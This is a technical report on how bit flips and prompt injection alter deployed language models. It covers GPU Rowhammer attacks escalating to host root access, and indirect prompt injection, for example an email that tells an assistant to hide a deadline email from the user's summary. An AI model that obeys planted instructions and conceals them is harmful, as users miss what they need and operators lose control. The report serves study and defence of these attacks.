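# Bit-flip and prompt attacks on the reliability of deployed language models

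## How can a flipped bit or a planted sentence change what a language model does?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word should come next and adding it, until the answer is complete. Organisations use these models to answer customers, write software, sort email and help security staff decide which warnings deserve attention. Bit flips and prompt injection are less familiar than most causes of software failure, and both can change a model's answers without changing its program code.

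A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. High-energy particles and ageing chips cause some flips by accident. In a bit-flip attack, someone changes a few chosen bits in a model's memory to alter its behaviour. In prompt injection, the attacker does not touch the hardware but puts text where the model will read it, to make the model follow instructions that its operator (the organisation running the service) or its user did not intend. Either attack can make a model label a break-in as harmless, and the label alone does not show whether the cause was a wrong number in memory or a sentence in a log file.

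### What is in memory when a model answers

Nearly all of the arithmetic happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with its own large memory. Most of that memory holds the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and used for every request. A model with eight billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, or about 128 billion bits. The GPU also receives the prompt, which is all the text the service gives the model: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number.

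The remaining large item is the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model calculates a "key" and a "value". When the model processes a later token, it compares it with the earlier keys to find which tokens are relevant, then draws on their values. This step is called attention. The GPU stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides the work into two stages. During "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. During "decode", it uses the newest token and the cache to produce the next token, and extends the cache. Each token of the answer therefore depends on everything before it, including any mistake.

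Many requests to one service begin with the same system prompt, so the stored results for that opening are the same each time. With prefix caching, the server keeps one copy of them for all these requests. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes how the serving program vLLM does this. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and gives each full block a fingerprint, calculated from its tokens and the preceding block's fingerprint. A request can reuse a block only if its whole text up to that point matches. All matching requests read the same physical copy in GPU memory. vLLM calculates the block once, never rewrites it, and does not check later that it is still intact. A block that no request is using stays in memory until the server needs the space, and it removes the least recently used blocks first, so the opening text of a busy service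 can remain there for a long time.

How far the effect of a flipped bit spreads depends on where the flip occurs. Huang and colleagues point out that a fault in the arithmetic affects a single pass through the model. If that pass still produces the same token, the only lasting effect is any wrong values it left in the KV cache. A corrupted weight is used in every later pass. A corrupted block of a shared system prompt affects every request that uses the prompt, but no others.

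### From a wrong number to a wrong word

Each pass gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest score, so a small numerical change affects the output only if it changes which token ranks first. Suppose a model has to finish a report on a suspicious login with either "benign" or "malicious", and the scores are 14.2 and 11.0. A disturbance that moves each score by 0.1 doesn't change the output, because "benign" still leads by a wide margin. If the scores are 12.62 and 12.58, the same disturbance can put "malicious" ahead.

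Near-ties of this kind are common enough that a model's output can change without any fault. GPUs process several requests together in a batch, and the composition of the batch slightly affects how the arithmetic rounds. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a different batch, without any bit flip, changed the model's output on 11 per cent of the Python programming problems they used. The changed programs were all correct but solved the problems in a different way. Counts of changed answers can therefore greatly overstate the damage, so wrong answers need to be measured separately.

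A reordering can also have large consequences, because each new token depends on the ones already written. Once the model has written "malicious" in the report, it may go on to supply reasons and recommend that someone lock the account. Many services draw the next token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, instead of using greedy decoding. A small disturbance then shifts the odds slightly instead of reversing a choice. Huang and colleagues switched off the random draw in their experiments so that any difference between two runs had to come from the fault they had introduced.

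A disturbance must also survive the rest of the network to affect the scores. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a model's early and middle layers tended to correct errors, while errors in the last three or four layers had less chance to fade. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasises that attention can spread one extreme value to many other tokens, and that connections skipping over layers carry it through the model. Both accounts can hold if the size of the error determines which one applies. That size depends on which bit flips and how the model stores its numbers.

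### One weight in two number formats

Many language models store their weights in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. Bit 15 gives the sign. Bits 14 to 7 hold the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and bits 6 to 0 hold the mantissa, which supplies the finer digits. For ordinary numbers the value is

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

where "1.mantissa" is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. Take a weight of 2^-6, or 0.0156. The stored exponent is 121, because 121 − 127 = −6, and the mantissa is zero.

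| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and mantissa afterwards | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111001 0000000 | 0.0156 |
| Bit 14 (top exponent bit) | 0 11111001 0000000 | 2^122, about 5.3 × 10^36 |
| Bit 6 (top mantissa bit) | 0 01111001 1000000 | 0.0234 |
| Bit 15 (sign) | 1 01111001 0000000 | −0.0156 |

The top exponent bit stands for 128, so flipping it raises the stored exponent from 121 to 249 and makes the actual exponent 249 − 127 = 122. The top mantissa bit stands for one half, so flipping it makes the weight one and a half times as large. The sign flip does not change the magnitude. Ko and colleagues derive general limits that explain these differences. A single mantissa flip changes a number by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size. An exponent flip has no such limit. It multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), where p is the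 position of the exponent bit, counted from zero at the low end. At the top position, p = 7, that factor is 2^128.

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, and flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks it. The top exponent bit is 0 in every BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights, so flipping it almost always enlarges the weight. If the weight's magnitude is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or "not a number". The other exponent bits are less dangerous for the weight in the example. Five of them hold a 1, and flipping any of these makes the weight smaller. Flipping bit 13 would reduce it to 2^-70, which is effectively zero, and the model would lose one small weight among billions. Flipping one of the two bits that hold a 0 would multiply the weight by 4 or 16.

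FP16, an older 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and it subtracts 15 from the stored exponent instead of 127. The same weight of 2^-6 therefore has a stored exponent of 9. The top exponent bit stands for 16, so flipping it raises the stored exponent to 25 and the weight to 2^(25 − 15) = 2^10, or 1,024. This 65,536-fold increase is a large error, but far smaller than the one the same flip produces in BF16. The largest finite number FP16 can represent is 65,504.

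Experiments by Huang and colleagues match the arithmetic. They flipped each bit position in FP16 separately and found that the model could tolerate most flips, but flipping bit 14 was catastrophic. When they compared formats, models recovered best with integer formats, followed by FP16, FP32 and then BF16. Integer formats do well because they have no exponent, so a flip in an 8-bit integer can shift the value by at most 128 steps. BF16 became popular because its wide range makes training more stable, but that range also makes a single bad flip more damaging.

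In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) targeted the top exponent bit of FP16 weights, where a flip causes the largest error, to ruin the accuracy of image-recognition models. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly activating the rows next to it. In a language model, the same kind of flip can turn the answers into nonsense, which reveals the fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore assume an attacker who prefers to flip the sign bit or the top mantissa bit, which leaves the output coherent.

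### How memory repairs flips, and how the repair fails

Server hardware has a standard protection against flips called an error-correcting code (ECC). It adds extra bits to the stored data so that the memory can detect a change and, within limits, identify it. A very simple example is a code that stores every bit four times. Its only valid codewords, 0000 and 1111, differ in all four places.

Suppose the memory stores 0000 and one bit flips, giving 0100. This word differs from 0000 in one bit and from 1111 in three, so the memory restores 0000. If two bits flip, the result might be 0110, which differs from each codeword in two bits. The memory detects the damage but can't determine which codeword was stored, so it reports an error. If three bits flip, the result might be 0111. This differs from 1111 in only one bit, so the memory changes it to 1111, records a successful correction and returns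 the wrong value. Engineers call this silent data corruption because nothing warns the program that the value is wrong.

Storing everything four times would take far too much memory, so practical codes calculate a few check bits from a long run of data. Any two valid codewords differ in at least four places, so the code still repairs one flip, detects two, and may handle three as if they were one.

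GPU memories store 2 bytes of error-correcting code (ECC) for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25 per cent, but published accounts differ on how those bytes are arranged. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from earlier measurements that NVIDIA's workstation cards protect each 16 bytes (128 bits) with one check byte. Ko and colleagues describe a single code with 16 check bits for all 256 data bits. The inferred layout can't be a textbook code that corrects every single flip and detects every double flip, because such a code needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, not eight.

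The number of check bits affects how well ECC detects larger errors. With 16 check bits, comparing the data with the check bits has 65,536 possible outcomes, and 272 of them indicate a single flipped bit in the 272-bit codeword. Heavy random damage would therefore look like a single flip about 0.4 per cent of the time, which agrees with the detection rate of about 99.6 per cent that Ko and colleagues give for errors of more than two bits. With 8 check bits there are only 256 outcomes, and 136 of them would indicate a single flip, so heavy damage could look like a repairable error more than half of the time. An operator who relies on ECC would want to know which arrangement the card uses.

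Even when ECC works as intended, it can interrupt the service. According to Lin and colleagues in *GPUThor*, an NVIDIA card repairs a single flip without interrupting the program and adds one to a counter that ordinary users can read. When a card of the Ampere generation (introduced in 2020) detects a double flip, it stops all running programs and is unusable until someone resets it. This replaces a possible wrong answer with an outage, which is usually less harmful. Some cards also run without ECC. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers switch it off, according to Lin and colleagues in *GPUHammer*, and customers have some incentive to do so on cards with GDDR memory (the type common on workstation GPUs), because ECC can slow the card down and takes up part of its memory.

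Memory ECC compares stored bits with stored check bits, so it cannot detect an arithmetic error that occurred before the GPU wrote the result to memory. It also does not protect against prompt injection, because every bit of the injected text is exactly what the sender wrote.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

Like a flipped bit, a planted sentence changes the output by changing the model's scores for possible next tokens, but it can do so even when the top scores are not close. The model calculates keys and values for the planted tokens as it does for all others, and later tokens draw on them through attention. This can shift the scores a long way toward the output the attacker requested. It happens without any malfunction in the calculation, because the developers trained the model to follow instructions in its input.

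A language model's input has no separate place for instructions. Yamamoto and Matsuura's test prompt shows how a service puts the text together. It opens with a marker for the operator's section, followed by a rule, some formatting requirements and a few polite phrases. The rule says that the assistant supports customers of a software company and must decline to give medical advice. A marker closes this section, another opens the user's turn, and the user's question follows. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, including the markers, which have an effect only because the model learned in training to treat the text around them differently.

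Database software had a similar problem when programs pasted customers' input into commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can train it to give the operator's section more weight than a retrieved web page, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will do so every time.

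In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model. A customer of the software company might write a message that gets the assistant to ignore the rule about medical advice. The attacker sees the reply at once and can try again with different wording. The operator bears most of the harm because it has lost control of its service.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a log, instead of prompting the model directly. A user unknowingly triggers the attack by asking for help with that material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, trace the distinction between direct and indirect injection to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and Greshake and colleagues in 2023. They ran a public competition in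 which participants wrote indirect injections against current models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent email. One message looks like marketing but tells the assistant to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the final answer also gave the user no sign of it. This requirement is sensible because users tend to look at the answer and not the long record of steps behind it. In other respects the conditions favoured the attacker, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both.

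A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The term describes the result, while direct and indirect injection describe how the text reaches the model, so the categories overlap. A user who talks the software company's assistant into giving harmless advice about a stiff neck has broken the operator's rule without a jailbreak, because the underlying model would normally give that advice. If the same user obtains instructions for a weapon, the message is a jailbreak and very likely breaks the operator's rules too. Most indirect injections need no jailbreak because they trigger actions the model is permitted to take, such as marking an email as read. The harm comes from the action being requested by an attacker instead of the user.

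### Three security settings

How much these threats matter depends on where the model runs and what it is allowed to do. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's logs and alerts for intrusions, and many such teams now use language models to summarise alerts and suggest a verdict. This is risky because intruders write some of the text the model reads. A log can record the user name typed at a failed login or the web address a visitor requested, and either can contain a sentence addressed to the model. A wrong verdict can lead the team to overlook an intrusion or spend hours on an event that never took place.

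An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to search, edit files, send messages or run programs, and acts on the results. A wrong token in a chat reply produces a wrong statement that a person may still question, but the same error may make an agent delete the wrong file. The result of that action then becomes input for the agent's next step.

Deliberate bit-flip attacks target shared GPUs. Cloud providers can let several customers take turns on one card, and both *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* assume the attacker is another customer with ordinary privileges and the right to run programs on the card. Yamamoto and Matsuura's scenario requires that the card has GDDR6 memory, that customers who do not trust each other share it without a hardware partition between them, and that flips go undetected. An organisation that runs its model on its own hardware, with no outside code on it, does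 not face this attacker, although accidental flips remain possible. The settings for bit-flip and prompt attacks can also overlap, as when a SOC uses an agent that a provider runs on a shared card.

Visibility is the hardest property to generalise about. The effects of random flips range from none to obvious nonsense. Attackers can choose flips that are harder to notice. *TFL* (2026), a paper on targeted flips in language models, cites SilentStriker, an attack that makes answers wrong but keeps the language fluent. Anyone who opens the right document can see a planted sentence, but the user may have asked the model to read that document so they don't have to.

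| | Accidental bit flip | Targeted bit flip | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access required | None; particles, ageing or defective chips cause it | The right to run programs on the same GPU, and a way to get the victim's data into memory cells that flip | The ability to write something the model will read, or to talk to it directly |
| How long the effect lasts | One pass for an arithmetic fault, plus whatever it leaves in the answer and the KV cache; until the operator reloads the model for a changed weight, or longer if the memory cell is defective | Until the operator reloads the model (weight) or the server discards the block (shared KV cache) | While the text remains in the model's input, and again whenever a new session reads it; actions already taken remain |
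| Whom it reaches | One request for an arithmetic fault; potentially everyone served from that copy of the model for a changed weight | Potentially everyone served from that copy of the model (weight), or all requests with the same opening text (shared KV cache) | The session with the attacker (direct), or every session that reads the planted text (indirect) |
| How visible it is | From no change to obvious nonsense; ECC, where active, reports many flips | Often low, since the attacker can choose flips that keep answers fluent; ECC, where active, repairs single flips and reports most larger errors | The text is readable in the input, but the final answer may give no sign of it |

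## How often does hardware corrupt a model by accident, and with what effect?

When ECC detects a flip that it can't repair, the GPU records the event in a log, and an operator can count the entries. Silent data corruption leaves no entry, so finding it requires checking the results of calculations while the hardware is running, which takes extra computing time. The logs record damage to stored data, whereas most of the silent corruption that researchers have traced to a cause began in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

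### Memory errors that the GPU reports

In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer that runs scientific and machine-learning jobs for universities across the United States. Delta has 448 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and 608 H100s, the A100's successor. The logs cover 9.6 million GPU-hours of service on the A100s and 2.1 million on the H100s.

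Cui and colleagues counted memory errors that ECC could not correct, which were double flips or single flips that recurred at the same address. The A100s had 34 such errors, or one every 283,000 GPU-hours, and the H100s had 24, or one every 89,000. They attribute the H100's higher error rate mainly to its larger memory, 96 gigabytes against 40. Per gigabyte, the time between errors was only about 25 per cent shorter on the H100, and with so few errors a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

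Memory size does not explain every difference between the A100s and the H100s. Only one of the 34 errors on the A100s was a double flip, compared with 17 of the 24 on the H100s. Cui and colleagues suggest that lower signalling voltages and trapped heat may make the H100s' newer memory more fragile. A few bad cards could also be the cause, because the H100 data cover only 146 days and Delta's staff replaced two H100s for memory faults in that time.

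At the H100 rate, a server with eight of these GPUs would report an uncorrectable memory error about once every 15 months. Such an error usually causes an interruption. In one case on Delta, a double flip ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours, and the machine then took no new work for 19 hours.

These figures exclude isolated single bit flips, because ECC corrects them and Delta's logs don't record them. They also exclude silent corruption, which by definition goes undetected. Cui and colleagues do not separate training jobs from inference jobs (those in which a finished model answers requests), so their rates describe the hardware under mixed use.

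### Corruption that the GPU does not report

In the largest direct search for silent corruption, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026) built a checker into the training software of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Training repeats some calculations to save memory, and the two results should match bit for bit, so the checker compares a short fingerprint of each. For large matrix multiplications and attention, it compares two sums that should be algebraically equal and repeats the calculation if they differ too much.

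In 35 million GPU-hours, the checker found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an error measure that was no longer a number. In the other 15, training continued with wrong values.

This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A single GPU would run for more than 200 years between incidents, but a training job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Other companies have reported rates of the same order. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure covers only corruption that stopped the job, so its full rate was probably higher.

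The incidents cluster on a few defective machines, so such averages do not give the risk for an individual GPU. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred. As ByteDance removed the faulty cards, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. Cosmic rays would not produce this pattern, and Meta (2025) also names defects in the silicon as a frequent cause. The practical risk for a small operator is therefore a card that becomes faulty and keeps corrupting results until someone replaces it. ByteDance's figures imply that a server with eight GPUs has a roughly 3 per cent chance per year of containing such a card.

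A defective GPU is hard to identify because it usually calculates correctly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. When they replayed the work that had exposed each defect, the share of replays with a wrong result ranged from all of them to one in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because a defect may affect only one type of circuit and only certain input numbers. Testing before deployment caught a quarter of the cases, and another 40 per cent appeared after about a year of service. According to the manufacturer's analysis, the likely cause is electrical resistance that drifts under heavy use.

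A GPU that passes its tests may not stay reliable. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it then passed every test, but the corruption returned a month later.

The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether memory can be a source of silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because ECC protects memory. Lei and colleagues describe a number that changed by one bit between being saved and being read. ECC reported no error, and they suspect that the protection failed. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it makes a clean ECC log weaker evidence that memory was not corrupted.

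The figure of 18 incidents is best read as a minimum. To save time, the checker tested only a sample of the matrix multiplications, and it did not test some simple operations. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that the checker did not cover.

How well the rate applies to inference is also uncertain, because defects that depend on the type of work and the numbers involved may appear more or less often when a model is answering questions. They would also be harder to detect. Comparing repeated calculations revealed 12 of the 18 incidents, but a model that is only answering requests normally does each calculation once.

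### How a fault-injection experiment works

Field studies can show that a calculation went wrong, but not how the error would have affected a user's answer. Researchers study that effect with fault injection.

Researchers start by choosing a fault model, which specifies how many bits change, in what kind of data and for how long. Huang and colleagues flip one bit per run, in either a weight or an intermediate result. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) scatters many flips through a model's weights at a fixed rate, to imitate faults in the on-chip memory of an AI accelerator. Because these fault models differ, the two studies' results are not interchangeable.

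Where ECC works, a single flip in memory never reaches the model, which is an argument for flipping two bits in experiments. But a double flip within one protected block normally stops the program rather than changing the answer. Huang and colleagues keep to single flips because some GPUs and on-chip circuits lack full protection, and because one flip is the smallest disturbance they can study. Real arithmetic faults often change more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting flip patterns. Some faults set a value to zero or made it infinite.

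Researchers must next choose where to inject the fault. Changing weights or intermediate results in the model's software is quick, but it leaves out faults in the GPU's other calculations, including the memory addresses it reads from. Simulating the chip's circuits captures those effects but is far too slow for long experiments with a language model. Flipping bits in individual GPU instructions is a compromise between the two.

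The researchers then run the same prompt with and without the fault, holding everything else constant, and classify the difference. If the output is the same, the model has masked the fault. The run may also fail visibly, with a crash or nonsensical text. Otherwise, the model gives a plausible but wrong answer, such as a fluent report that calls a break-in harmless.

This last category matters most to users, but the published measures capture it poorly. Counts of changed words include harmless rephrasings. Test accuracy excludes these but does not distinguish a believable mistake from gibberish.

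### What a single random flip does

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of bit flips at the instruction level. They ran six small models from the GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3 families on an A100 and flipped bits in registers, the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction is using. They ran each model 4,000 times with one to eight flips, and counted a run as abnormal if the program crashed or any output token changed.

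On average, 21.7 per cent of runs were abnormal with one flip and 85.6 per cent with eight. Independent faults would produce almost exactly the same increase. If each flip has a 78.3 per cent chance of doing nothing, the chance that all eight do nothing is 0.783^8, or about 14 per cent, which leaves 86 per cent of runs abnormal. These averages therefore show no sign that the flips make each other worse.

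Most of the abnormal runs were crashes. In a separate set of 3,000 single-flip runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 cases in which the run finished with changed text. If that total covers all six models, only about 1 per cent of flips changed the text. Crashes are common because the GPU constantly calculates memory addresses, and an address with a flipped bit can point to memory the program isn't allowed to read. Of the 200 cases of changed text, 89 per cent came from wrong numbers and the rest from wrong but valid addresses. In one example, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

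Huang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, which is closer to what a user would notice. They tested three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 sets of questions and programming problems, and injected a fault ten times for each question in every setting. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell most on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent. Among tasks with longer answers, it fell most on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 42.4 to 37.4 per cent.

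| | Chai and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights | Three, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights |
| Fault | One to eight flips in registers used by GPU instructions | One flip in a weight or an intermediate result |
| What counts as damage | A crash, or any changed token | A lower share of correct answers |
| Effect of one flip | 21.7 per cent of runs abnormal, mostly crashes | Accuracy lower by up to 5 percentage points |
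| Left out | Whether a changed answer was actually wrong | Crashes from corrupted addresses |

The two sets of results are compatible, despite the gap between 21.7 per cent and 5 points. Chai and colleagues' figure is the lower one once crashes are excluded, which Huang and colleagues' method cannot produce. A random instruction may handle an address, a counter or an unimportant number, whereas Huang and colleagues always alter a number that belongs to the model.

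Sun and colleagues (2025) earlier studied complete inference runs, from the prompt to the finished answer. Huang and colleagues consider this approach too coarse because it measures the overall damage without locating the stage or layer where it arises.

### Where a flip does most damage

The top exponent bit stood out in both experiments. Chai and colleagues ran 500 tests per model at each of ten positions in 32-bit registers. Flips in the lower positions changed the output without a crash in about 1 per cent of runs or fewer. Flips at bit 30, the top exponent bit, did so in 23.4 per cent of runs for GPT2 and 24.2 per cent for Llama3.2. Flips at bit 28, which is also in the exponent, rarely had this effect, probably because that bit already holds a 1 in most small numbers. Crashes followed no such pattern and were common at every position, since any wrong bit in an address can cause one.

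The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues found that faults after the first token had almost no effect on multiple-choice tests, where the first token is usually the answer. Longer answers stay vulnerable for longer, especially to a damaged weight, which the model reuses for every token. When the fault occurred while the model was reading the prompt, average accuracy on HumanEval was 40.2 per cent after an arithmetic fault and 38.2 per cent after a weight fault.

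The experiments agree less on which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found the final layers only slightly more vulnerable than the rest. For the Phi model on ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent after faults in the first 29 layers and just over 80 per cent after faults in the last three. Chai and colleagues found some of their highest error rates at the start of the network, including a rate near 30 per cent in the first layer of the larger Llama3.2 model.

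Their definitions of damage could account for this. An error in an early layer passes through the rest of the network, which can change the wording along the way, and Chai and colleagues count any new wording as an error even if the answer is still right. They also have little data on each layer, because they spread 5,000 runs over as many as 36 layers and most of the flips had no effect. The evidence for fragile final layers is somewhat better, because Huang and colleagues tested the same type of fault in different layers.

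Position also helps explain why some components are more vulnerable than others. In tests by Chai and colleagues, the weakest component was the output layer, which turns the model's last internal result into scores for the next token and has no later layer to dampen its errors. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18 per cent of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the text, against 3 to 6 per cent for attention and the feed-forward layers. Huang and colleagues tested only the last block before the output layer, and found that its weakest part was the step that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. A fault there cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0 to 76.8 per cent. They argue that compression concentrates an error, while expansion dilutes it.

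Losses on different tasks should be compared relative to the fault-free scores. Scores fell by at most 5.0 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 2.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These losses are 12 per cent and 4 per cent of the fault-free scores. The code scores may have fallen further because a program has to pass every test to count as correct. A task can also appear robust because the models do poorly on it even without faults. Huang and colleagues give this explanation for a multilingual test on which the models scored 44 per cent without faults and flips made little difference.

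### What an average over random faults hides

The fall in BoolQ accuracy from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent probably comes from about one flip in twenty ruining the answer while the rest do nothing, rather than from every flip making the model slightly worse. The models in that test used 16-bit numbers, so a random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16. If that flip always destroyed the answer and flips in the other 15 positions never did, the models would lose 6.3 per cent of their correct answers. They lost 5.1 per cent. The calculation doesn't prove that a single position is responsible, but it suggests there was little widespread mild damage.

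The results for Llama3.2 follow the same pattern. If flips occurred equally often at all 32 bit positions, bit 30 alone would account for more than half of the silent changes in its output.

Errors this severe tend to show up as nonsense. Smaller disturbances are more likely to produce believable wrong answers, but random tests provide very few examples of them. In the lower bit positions, the rate of silent changes was roughly 0.2 to 1 per cent, so a set of 500 runs contains one to five cases, some of which may be harmless changes of wording. That many runs is enough to estimate how often a model crashes, but too few to establish how often a random flip makes it call a malicious login benign. The results are even less informative about an attacker who can choose which bit to flip.

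## Can an attacker flip bits in the memory of a GPU?

An attacker can flip bits in the memory of some GPUs. Between 2025 and August 2026, three research groups did this on NVIDIA GPUs with programs that had no special privileges. The first attack produced eight flips and ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models. The latest produces tens of thousands, and researchers have used it to take full control of the computer containing the GPU, even with ECC switched on.

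### How Rowhammer works

GPU memory is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the memory has to open, or "activate", a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation drains a little charge from cells in the neighbouring rows. Normally this does no harm, because the memory refreshes every row many times a second, restoring the lost charge. But a program that activates one row often enough between two refreshes can drain a weak cell in a neighbouring row enough to flip its bit, and the next refresh then preserves the wrong value.

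The attacking program reads only its own memory, so the rules that keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent the attack. But the damage occurs in a row that may belong to someone else.

Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. According to figures that Lin and colleagues cite in *GPUHammer*, a flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Few cells are weak enough to flip, and an attacker can't choose where they are. But many of them flip again when hammered in the same way, so an attacker can find weak cells in its own share of the memory and then try to get the victim's data placed there.

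Manufacturers responded by building a defence called target row refresh into the memory chip. It looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate decoy rows to keep it from detecting the rows that cause the bit flips.

### The first flips on a GPU

Researchers had been flipping bits in computers' main memory for about a decade before anyone managed it on a separate GPU card. GPUs seemed safer for several reasons. Their memory takes about four times as long to answer a request as a CPU's, which limits how many row activations a simple program can fit between refreshes. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses belong to which rows, and it hides physical addresses even from administrators. Researchers also had no open test equipment for this type of memory, so they knew little about its built-in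 defence.

Lin and colleagues solved the speed problem by running many activations in parallel, which GPUs do well, and worked out the row layout by measurement. They attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and obtained eight flips in four of its banks, which are separately operated sections of the memory.

A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) later measured the accuracy of the same five models in *GPUBreach* at 57 to 80 per cent before any tampering. The flip must therefore have left them close to 0.1 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

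It was unclear whether eight flips on one card reflected a general weakness or an unusually poor card.

### From one flip to the whole computer

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of the eight newer-generation RTX 6000 Ada cards. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so two cards of the same model can differ greatly.

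On one A6000, the improved method produced 379 flips in four banks, compared with 11 flips for the original GPUHammer code. Of the larger set, 347 changed a 0 to a 1, which is the more harmful direction for a model's weights.

With more flips to choose from, an attacker can target page tables, which are more valuable than a model's weights. Page tables are stored in GPU memory and translate each program's private addresses into physical locations. They keep programs apart because a program can reach only the locations its entries point to. A flip can redirect one of the attacker's entries to a different location. If that location holds more of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can rewrite them and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory. Entries can also point to the host computer's memory, so the attack can spread beyond the GPU.

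Hu and colleagues used a flipped page table entry to read and write all of the host's memory. Another team's attack, GeForge, does much the same by corrupting the page directory, the level above the page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host computer only when its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts a device such as a GPU to certain parts of the host's memory, and many Ubuntu Linux computers leave it disabled. Disabling it makes the attack easier, so Tom's Hardware has it backwards when it reports that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled.

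In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues attacked the host from the GPU with the IOMMU on. The GPU could still access some host memory that it shares with NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the card. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from this shared memory without checking them. They wrote false values to the shared memory, which made the driver corrupt protected memory on the host, and their program gained root privileges (full administrator rights).

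The researchers found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an A6000 GPU. Nine were in positions suitable for the attack, or about one for every three hours of searching. Once they had a suitable flip, they gained control of the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds.

An attacker with this control can overwrite whatever they choose, so they no longer need to find vulnerable bits in a model. Lin and colleagues copied weights from a running language model and recovered another program's secret cryptographic keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of all five image models to about 0.1 per cent, while their running time stayed within 7 per cent of normal. The weights remained correct, so an operator who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

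### Why ECC stopped these attacks but not GPUThor

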